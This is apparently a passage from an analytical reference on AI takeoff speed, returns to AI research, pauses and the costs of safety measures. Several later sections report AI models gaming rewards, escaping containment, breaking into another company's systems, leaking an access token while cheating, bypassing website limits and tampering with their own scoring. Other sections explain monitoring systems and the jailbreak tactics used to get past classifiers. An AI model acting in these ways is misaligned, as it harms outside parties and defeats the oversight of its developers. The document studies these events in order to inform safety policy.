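As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Task length rose with the computing power used in training at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly at the top. They do not consider this decisive. The forecast also assumes there is no software explosion, so it describes a world where computing power is the only real bottleneck. With strong software feedback,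 AI could reach the same milestones before slower chip growth had much effect.

### Chips bought during a pause

If the number of chips is fixed, a one-off delay pushes back every later milestone by its full length. A developer whose stock of chips keeps growing resumes with more computing power and makes up some of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays the first new milestone by 12 months but the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. The stock of chips quadruples during the pause, which at first doubles the speed of research, so progress that would have taken 18 months takes 11.2.

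A pause delays distant milestones less than near ones. The same pause delays a milestone 36 months away by 2.0 months and one 72 months away by about a week. Permanently halving research computing delays them by 5.4 and 5.9 months. Growth in computing power therefore almost eliminates the long-run delay from a pause, but a permanent cut still causes a small lasting delay. A later pause causes a longer delay because less time remains to catch up. For example, a 12-month pause in month 15 delays the end by 10.6 months.

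A developer does not have to use all its new chips to catch up. Gan points out that if it starts τ months late, it can follow the original path exactly with a smaller research share, because

x × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x × K(u)

The left side is the late starter's research computing u months into its path, and the right side is the same quantity for the original path. He calls this the replay identity. After a year's pause, research needs 12.5% of the developer's computing power instead of 50%, which leaves 37.5% for safety work or customers. Every later milestone then arrives exactly a year late.

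### Do pauses backfire?

If developers resume at full speed, a pause shortens the time they spend with the most capable AI. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start gives the developer an extra year with its weakest system, but cuts the time spent in the upper half of the capability range from 2.9 months to 2.1. Critics of pauses call the potential for rapid progress that builds up during a pause an overhang.

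*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* develops this worry for a pause that begins before the takeoff. In the model, a takeoff starts when spending, chip efficiency and software efficiency together reach a fixed total. If software stops improving while spending and chip efficiency keep rising, the takeoff starts with more chips in place and more software improvements still to find. Developers can then run more AI researchers on an easier problem.

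The simulation tests faster spending, not a pause, though the author expects the two to have similar effects. When developers use up the room for extra spending three times as fast before the takeoff, its maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Most of the increase comes from an assumed link between spending and the number of AI researchers. Without the link, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author chose some parameters arbitrarily and warns that the link may be much too strong. One commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, although it grows as the world makes more AI chips.

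In Gan's model, a pause never makes any milestone arrive earlier. The backfire argument is about how fast AI moves through the dangerous levels, so it depends on what happens when the pause ends. A regulator could require developers to restart with the smaller research share from the replay identity, which removes the speed-up. It could also limit chip purchases during the pause, and if the chip stock did not grow at all, the full 12-month delay would remain. Gan also finds that an early pause can lower the total risk even when AI progresses faster afterwards, though that might not hold if danger rises more than in proportion to speed.

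Developers might also buy fewer chips during a long halt. Gan assumes the stock of chips grows regardless, which is reasonable over a year or two because companies sign contracts for computing power well in advance. He expects a developer that couldn't use its freed chips would eventually build less computing capacity. But if it could sell that computing power to customers, it would have the money and a reason to keep buying.

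A planned restart does not help against a rival that breaks the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause together, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips by then. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect a breach and respond, so both countries must spend more on monitoring. Under Gan's illustrative costs, monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to hold after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to almost 32 months.

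## How large are the returns to AI research?

If the stock of chips is fixed and the first doubling of software takes one month, a permanent 20% cut in research productivity delays a millionfold improvement in software by more than ten months when r = 0.8, but by only 1.3 months when r = 1.6. Published estimates of r for AI software range from below 0.8 to above 1.6, so nobody yet knows which delay is closer to the truth.

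### Dividing output growth by input growth

When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (1.33 doublings) and that research staff at the leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold (1.24 doublings), which gives an r of 1.07.

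Both numbers are hard to measure. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the one in the top row of the table. The right-hand column shows the r that each estimate would imply on its own, assuming the same growth in staff.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to answer graduate-level science questions at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
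| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on the size of the training run, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The top row is closest to what the theory needs, because the cost of running an AI determines how many AI researchers fit on a given stock of chips. But it is based on the prices of a few open-weight models over 19 months. The bottom row comes from an experiment in which researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Nearly all of a 7,000-fold gain came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of the training run. The other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6 over eleven years.

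If software progress really needs ever larger training runs, r would be far below 1 once the stock of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may instead have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were building large runs, and might find different ones if they had to work with a fixed stock of chips.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. If it includes the computing power developers use for experiments as well as their staff, its growth rises to about 3.2-fold a year and Tadepalli's r falls to 0.8. Measuring it by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows by only about 23% a year, would raise r to more than 4. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the best efficiency figures in April 2024.

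AI's own contribution is the hardest input to observe. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI developers spend on running AI for research. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates of r that count only human staff would leave out this growth.

### Published estimates

The best historical data come from chess. In 2024 Epoch AI studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much playing strength each update adds. More computing time also makes the program stronger, so Epoch AI could convert each update into an equivalent amount of extra computing. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible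 but not likely.

Epoch AI had only one average growth rate each for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two types of mathematical solver, and it measured research input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. All four median estimates of r were above 1, though the data did not rule out values below 1. For the whole US economy, r is much lower, at about 0.3.

Tadepalli sets his own result beside the later estimates, which include two that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025.

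| Estimate | Year | Central value of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 (historical) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson | 2025 | None | 1–4 | Efficiency doubling times and growth of research inputs |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill | 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Progress in computer vision |
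| Ho and Whitfill | 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Progress in language models |
| Tadepalli | October 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Efficiency of running and training AI; company staff |

The central values look closer together than the evidence justifies. Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 by repeatedly adjusting an older Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training methods also make smarter models possible, then raise it to 4 to include gains from better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware, on which easy discoveries remain. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for r falling as software improves between now and 2030.

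The series would end at about 0.4 without the two upward steps, and at 4 without the three downward ones. The doubling for smarter models matters most, and it is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

The estimates also differ in how they treat experiments. If experiments take two-thirds of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill consider about right, and σ between AI work and experiments is 1, then r falls by two-thirds when chips are fixed. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models would become 0.63, with a range of 0.36 to 1.07. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for the compute bottleneck, partly because work on fine-tuning and tools needs fewer chips. The size of the bottleneck can therefore determine whether r is above or below 1.

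### How often both conditions for an explosion hold

Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion are that an efficiency return, r, and a capability return, which covers the shrinking human share of tasks, both exceed 1. Nobody can observe the human share directly, so he infers it from METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete.

He starts with how long skilled people took to do 96 of METR's test tasks. Most were short, but the few long ones accounted for most of the working hours. From this distribution he calculates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software rather than extra computing power. With σ = 0.61, he gets a capability return of 3.45, well above the efficiency return of 1.07.

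He then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli says the 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, so it is not a forecast. He says the data, which come from historical AI development, are too noisy to support a precise probability. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and it treats AI that judges research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency on that task.

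He is more confident that the efficiency condition is the harder one to meet, since the efficiency return was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning everything else. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

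### Falling returns near the limits of software

All of these estimates describe r at one time, and r probably falls as easy improvements run out. Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the ceiling in their simulations by comparing AI training with human learning. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10,000 times as much computing to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would improve training efficiency by about four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.

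They expect another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the efficiency of human learning, because a brain sees little data, much of it irrelevant to its work, and has biological constraints that software does not. Adding the two ranges gives the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in their simulations. They call this a massive uncertainty and say it involves a fair amount of guesswork.

If r falls linearly from a starting value r₀ to zero at the limit, it drops below 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance, measured in orders of magnitude. At r₀ = 1.2 this fraction is a sixth, so if the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress speeds up until software has improved about 70-fold, then slows down. At r₀ = 2.4 the fraction is 58%, so progress speeds up for more than six orders of magnitude.

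A constant proportional cost delays the turning point but doesn't change the level of software at which it occurs. A permanent human share of 10%, with σ = 1, would lower the starting value of r from 1.2 to 1.08. Progress would then begin to slow after software had improved about 6.5-fold. When r starts only a little above 1, a cost that lowers it can remove most of the accelerating phase.

### Three years of progress in one year

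A model with a limit has no singularity, so Davidson and Houlden instead estimate how many years' worth of recent AI progress software alone could produce in a short time. They put the chance of at least three years' progress within one year at about 60%, and of at least ten years' progress at about 20%. Within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. They treat only the first digit of these estimates as meaningful.

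A constant percentage cut in research productivity can change whether software progress meets a deadline, even though the shape of the path stays the same. For example, if software would make three years' progress in 11 months, a 10% cut would stretch this to 12.2 months and miss a one-year deadline.

In the simulation, the initial speed-up from full automation ranges from 2 to 32, with every doubling equally likely, and halving the speed-up makes the whole explosion take twice as long. A 10% cut in productivity therefore has the same effect as a 10% smaller speed-up. With the other inputs held fixed, it can lower the chance of meeting a deadline by at most ln(1/0.9)/ln(16), or about 4 percentage points. The limit is about 8 points for a 20% cut and 25 points for a 50% cut.

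Their unrounded chance of three years' progress in one year is 57%. With a 20% cut it would be between 49% and 57%, so the cut could lower the chance to about even.

A pause also makes the deadline harder to meet. A three-month pause in a one-year period leaves nine months for research, which has the same effect on whether the deadline is met as a permanent 25% cut in productivity. In a four-month period, the same pause is equivalent to a 75% cut.

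### Acceleration at Anthropic

Most of the data behind these estimates predate the heavy use of AI in AI research. The most direct evidence about 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

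The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of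 their models.

The result is better evidence about the speed of research than about r. If software supplies half of all AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the other half has not sped up, then software progress must be about 2.8 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. That is already within the range of 2 to 32 that they expect from full automation, although people still do part of the research. They warn that earlier systems may use up easy improvements before full automation arrives, which would make the later explosion smaller than their main simulation implies.

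Progress can also speed up when r is below 1. In Jones's law, this happens whenever λ times the growth rate of research effort exceeds β times the growth rate of software. Suppose that effort, including the work of AI, grows 7.4-fold in a year while software efficiency grows 2.7-fold, and λ is 0.6. If r is 1.2, the pace of software progress rises at a rate that would double it in about a year. If r is 0.8, the doubling would take about a year and a half. Chips, staff and the share of work that AI does are all growing, and together they can more than offset the rising difficulty of research for a while.

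The usual estimate of r also fails in these conditions because it assumes steady growth. In both examples, dividing the growth of software by the growth of effort gives 0.5. A company that is speeding up will therefore seem to have a lower r than it has.

METR's evidence on bottlenecks is more relevant to r. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or research feedback.) If ideas were quickly getting harder to find, we would expect some sign of it by now. But METR looked only about a year ahead, and over that time an r of 0.9 would be hard to tell from an r of 1.1.

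Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds without ever more chips and staff depends on r. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its safety policy for progress that is, or will soon be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

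### What better measurements would show

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into steps that companies could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

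To see how close AI is to that threshold, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. The best Claude model had gained 16 points over the same period, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

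The conclusion also depends on r. With 9% per point, the loop would sustain itself if r were above about 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is 1.89 for language models. If the true productivity gain were only twofold, r would have to be above about 3.6.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish three main things: the growth of software efficiency inside the company; the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI; and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. The spending shares would help because a company that spends well puts more into the inputs that matter more, so the growth of its research effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending.

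Even with company records, it would be hard to tell how much staff, chips and AI use each contributed to progress, because all three have grown together. A developer could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest varying the number of AI workers instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

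A trial like this could, within months, measure λ and the value of σ between labour and experiments. It would not measure β, which describes how much harder research becomes after software has improved. Measuring β would require repeating the trial as software improves, with the same resources each time, and nobody has published such a series.

### How safety costs change the odds

Even with the current data, the estimates can show which safety costs change the chance of an explosion. The calculation in the table is original to this reference. It assumes that Tadepalli's efficiency return is log-normally distributed, with a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The last column instead uses Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6, with every doubling in that range equally likely.

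| Safety cost | r needed for an explosion | Cases with an explosion (Tadepalli's estimates) | Cases with an explosion (Davidson and Houlden's range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 56% | 58% |
| Constant 10% cost | 1.00 | 56% | 58% |
| People keep 10% of tasks, σ = 1 | 1.11 | 47% | 54% |
| People keep 20% of tasks, σ = 1 | 1.25 | 36% | 48% |
| People keep 50% of tasks, σ = 1 | 2.00 | 8% | 27% |

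A constant cost of any size below 100% leaves the odds as they were, because it does not change r.

Keeping a share h of the tasks for people multiplies r by 1 − h, which rules out an explosion in cases where r is only slightly above 1. Tadepalli's estimates cluster near 1, so a 10% human share lowers the percentage of cases with an explosion by 9 points, compared with only about 5 points on the wider range. To lower that percentage to 10%, people would have to keep about 47% of the tasks on Tadepalli's estimates and about 65% on the wider range.

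The calculation simplifies the problem by holding r constant, although r probably falls as software improves, and by assuming that developers comply with the rule. It also assumes that σ is 1, because at any lower value a permanent human share would rule out an explosion in every case.

The uncertainty also matters for limits on efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that, at his central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion. Under the same log-normal assumption, a fixed 6% reduction would still allow an explosion in about half of cases. A regulator would have to measure the return and tighten the limit if the return was higher than the central estimate.

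## How large are real safety costs, and which kind are they?

The examples so far used round numbers, such as a 20% cut in research productivity or a three-month pause. AI developers have published only a few figures that could replace them. Two of these figures describe proportional costs. Classifiers that screen customers' conversations for misuse now add about 1% to the computing cost of running a model, and monitoring AI agents inside OpenAI adds roughly 20% to the cost of the work it covers. Developers have also disclosed how long some halts lasted.

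How much a safety measure slows AI research depends on the stage at which it applies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts safeguards into those that apply during research, during use by the company's own staff and after release to customers. The first two kinds affect the research loop directly, and the third only indirectly.

### Misuse classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that read customers' conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a prototype that was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests, followed by a cheaper version. The cheaper version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It still raised computing costs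 by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Attackers then found ways around it, such as splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or having Claude answer in code words. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the older system.

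They then cut the computation the new classifier needs by a factor of about 40. A linear probe, which is a simple calculation on Claude's internal activity, screens every conversation and adds almost no computation. Only the roughly 5.5% of conversations that look suspicious go on to a full classifier. The final system adds about 1% to total computation and refuses 0.05% of queries, and testers found serious weaknesses at about a quarter of the rate for the older system.

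At any moment, this is a proportional cost. Over about a year, though, it rose by half and then fell more than twentyfold, which fits Cotton-Barratt's idea of an ongoing problem. The 1% covers only one category of misuse, so screening for others would add to it.

### How customer costs can reach research

Holding back a release also loses a developer customers without necessarily slowing its research. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. Its own staff could still use its models, and did so to look for weak points in the company's test environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists partner-first and slower releases alongside training pauses as ways of "pacing", but in the takeoff model only the training pauses directly affect the research loop.

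Safeguards on customer products can still slow research if computing power is scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra model was using so much capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position has to take the chips for any new safeguard from customers or from research.

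Gan's scenario starts with 50% of chips in capabilities research and 45% serving customers. If classifiers add 23.7% to the computing needed to serve customers, and the company takes all the extra chips from research, research computing falls by about 21%. If they add 1%, it falls by about 1%. A long delay in release could also reduce the revenue that pays for new chips, which would slow the growth of computing power. No developer has published an estimate of that loss.

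### Monitoring inside the research loop

The most useful figure for a cost inside the loop comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote it in August, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. Its new monitoring system starts with cheap detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, though it varies a lot between workloads. (Inference is running a model, as opposed to updating it in training.)

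A 20% overhead on inference adds less than 20% to research computing as a whole, because some of that computing goes to other work. OpenAI does not say how much of its research computing the monitoring covers, so the table gives the delay for three possible shares over the twenty doublings of software efficiency used earlier. As before, the first doubling takes one month and β is 0.5. The table assumes that the stock of chips is fixed and that the developer spreads the loss over all its research.

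| Share of research computing that OpenAI-style monitoring covers | Delay at r = 0.8 (months) | Delay at r = 1 (months) | Delay at r = 1.6 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

A complete two-week halt would add about half a month in every case. Monitoring half of all research computing adds about the same delay at r = 1.6 and more than three times as much at r = 0.8.

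Monitoring partly resembles a rising cost, because OpenAI requires more of it for more capable models. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it covers every use with tools. But coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the cost has an upper limit unless the overhead on each unit of monitored work also keeps rising. A cost with an upper limit can postpone an explosion but not prevent it.

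Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a clearer case of a rising cost. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a flawed environment can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, partly because a person had to judge every one that its automated tools flagged. Research did not slow down to wait for the reviewers. Problems got through, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A developer can avoid a rising cost for a while by checking less carefully. A takeoff model would then show no delay, but the risk would grow.

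OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, so that safeguards improve along with the models they guard. If that happens, the human part of the cost might stop rising.

No leading developer has published the share of its computing power that goes to safety. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a shift of resources towards safety, but neither gave a percentage. Proposals for a minimum safety share would therefore have no public baseline, and regulators would have to decide whether monitoring, security and quality control count as safety.

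### Halts after incidents

Both companies stopped some work in 2026 after their models misbehaved. The table draws on their own accounts and, for a second OpenAI halt, on TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

| Start | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded recent training of Mythos Preview, which had learned to game its rewards | 3 days of training lost |
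| April | Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| Summer | Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Still on hold on 18 August |
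| September | OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models | About four weeks |

The last figure is the time between OpenAI announcing the halt and announcing the restart. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the restart, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new containment measures.

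These halts probably delayed AI progress by less than their full length, because each covered only part of the work. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman still expected new models soon after the August pause but said that later releases would be affected. The September halt may have set OpenAI back more than four weeks, because OpenAI decided to start a new training run instead of resuming work on the model that had escaped its restricted environment, and so lost the time already spent on that model.

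OpenAI says its stricter security caused large costs and delays for frontier research, but gives no total. The security rules also delayed safety research, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

Staff time is another one-off cost. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had finished by early summer. Moving product engineers mainly delays features for customers. Anthropic also moved researchers away from training models, which slows the loop, but it doesn't say how many.

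A halt is a one-off delay only if it does not recur. OpenAI announced two within about six weeks. If every new generation of models causes an incident that stops work for a month, the halts will act like a per-cycle check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that developers need predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Unplanned halts are also hard to model because their timing depends on when something goes wrong and whether anyone notices.

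In October, Anthropic instead cut live web access for internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The restriction affects evaluations for as long as it is in place, so it acts more like a proportional cost than a halt. There is no public figure for how much it slows them.

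### How long do checks take?

Per-cycle checks are the least well measured of the four kinds. No leading developer publishes how long a new model waits before its own researchers may use it, which is the delay the takeoff model uses as an input. Some testing periods before public release are known. According to OpenAI's safety report on its o1 models, outside testers had access from early August to mid-September 2024, about six weeks. But they tested versions from different stages of training, so testing overlapped with development for much of that period and did not add a six-week wait.

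Testing can take a lot of work without taking much time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, which fifty people could do in a working week. However, the one serious weakness they found took 30 hours to discover, which suggests that each tester needs a minimum amount of time however many testers there are. The developers also ran the classifiers on real conversations for a month in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without blocking them, so the month did not delay customers.

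New rules in 2026 add checks that could delay research more. Anthropic now requires every repaired environment to pass a new review before it is used in another training run. OpenAI is doing smaller training runs and evaluations before its largest run to gather evidence that its safeguards work. If it does this for every large run, the smaller runs are a per-cycle check that is hard to overlap with the large run, because the check is meant to come first.

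Monitoring can also delay a run while it is under way. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The time lost depends on how often teams pause, which OpenAI has not published. In the September escape, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

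### Reserving expensive safeguards for dangerous tasks

In *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen proposes reserving expensive safeguards for the most dangerous tasks. He offers this plan as a reply to the common objection that competitors will undercut any company that has a high safety tax. The objection assumes that the tax applies to everything the company's AI does.

Suppose that a fraction p of tasks needs safeguards that multiply their cost by m. The other tasks cost the same as before, so the total becomes (1 − p) + p × m times its former level. The extra cost is therefore

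overhead = p(m − 1)

This is where the earlier figure of 9% comes from, with 1% of tasks costing ten times as much. Gooen's own example, in which 0.1% of tasks cost a hundred times as much, gives about 10%. He suggests spending the money on extra oversight while the AI works, or on separate AI agents trained and vetted for reliability. An agent too expensive for everyday use could also help train cheaper ones.

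He says developers could isolate the dangerous tasks by learning to recognise them, or by designing their systems so that only a few tasks can do serious harm. Companies do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send requests.

The classifiers are evidence that this can work. Escalating 5.5% of conversations instead of all of them would by itself cut the cost of the second stage by a factor of about 18, if the escalated conversations are of average length. But finding the dangerous tasks also has a cost. In an earlier design, a small classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one, and the screening made up about 77% of the total cost. If screening adds a fraction d to the cost of every task, the overhead becomes d + p(m − 1). The linear probe helped so much because it made d almost zero.

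Missing a dangerous task is a more serious problem than the cost of screening. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly large reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of leading models. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, and its July incidents happened in evaluations run by outside partners.

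A supporter of Gooen's argument could fairly answer that tests of hacking ability belonged on any list of dangerous tasks, so the companies only needed a better list. That answer is less convincing for the September escape, in which the model found a way out of its restricted environment while trying to answer a research question. Another OpenAI model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof. Few people would have put either task in the most dangerous 1%. Gooen accepts that his approach would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort.

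The share of dangerous tasks may also be much higher inside AI research than elsewhere. Gooen lists the development of leading language models among the tasks that matter most. If 30% of research work needed safeguards that made it ten times as expensive, the overhead would be 270%, and with λ = 0.6 research would run at a little under half its normal speed. OpenAI instead adds roughly 20% overhead to nearly all tool use by its strongest models, so p is large but m is only 1.2. A company could get the same overhead by making 2% of the work eleven times as expensive.

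Since p cannot exceed 1, the overhead cannot exceed m − 1, so safeguards with a fixed m are another bounded cost.

### Safety work that speeds research up

Some safety work may have a negative cost because it also makes training more efficient. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments. Some rewarded cheating, but others had broken tasks or configuration errors. Training on a broken task wastes computing power even if it isn't dangerous. Anthropic does not say how many environments were simply broken or how much fixing them improved its models.

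The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of how much improvement would make up for the time spent on the work. If the freeze had stopped all research for a month, a lasting 5% increase in research speed would recover that month on a path that would otherwise take 21 months, and a 10% increase would recover it on a path of 11 months. The true threshold is lower because the company froze changes to environments, not training itself. In the fast case with r = 1.6, where twenty doublings take 5.2 months, a 10% gain saves only about two weeks. Repairs of this kind are therefore more likely to recover the time they take if developers make them well before a fast takeoff starts.

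Safety work can also save time by preventing halts. To learn what its checks had prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. None of the publicly available models Anthropic ran through the same simulations misbehaved as badly.

A safety check that slows research by 1% for a year delays it by about four days. If an incident would stop research for four weeks, the check saves time on average when it lowers the chance of such an incident that year by more than about 13 percentage points. Nobody has published an estimate of that reduction for any real check, and the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company.

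## What do proposals for pacing AI development do in simulated takeoffs?

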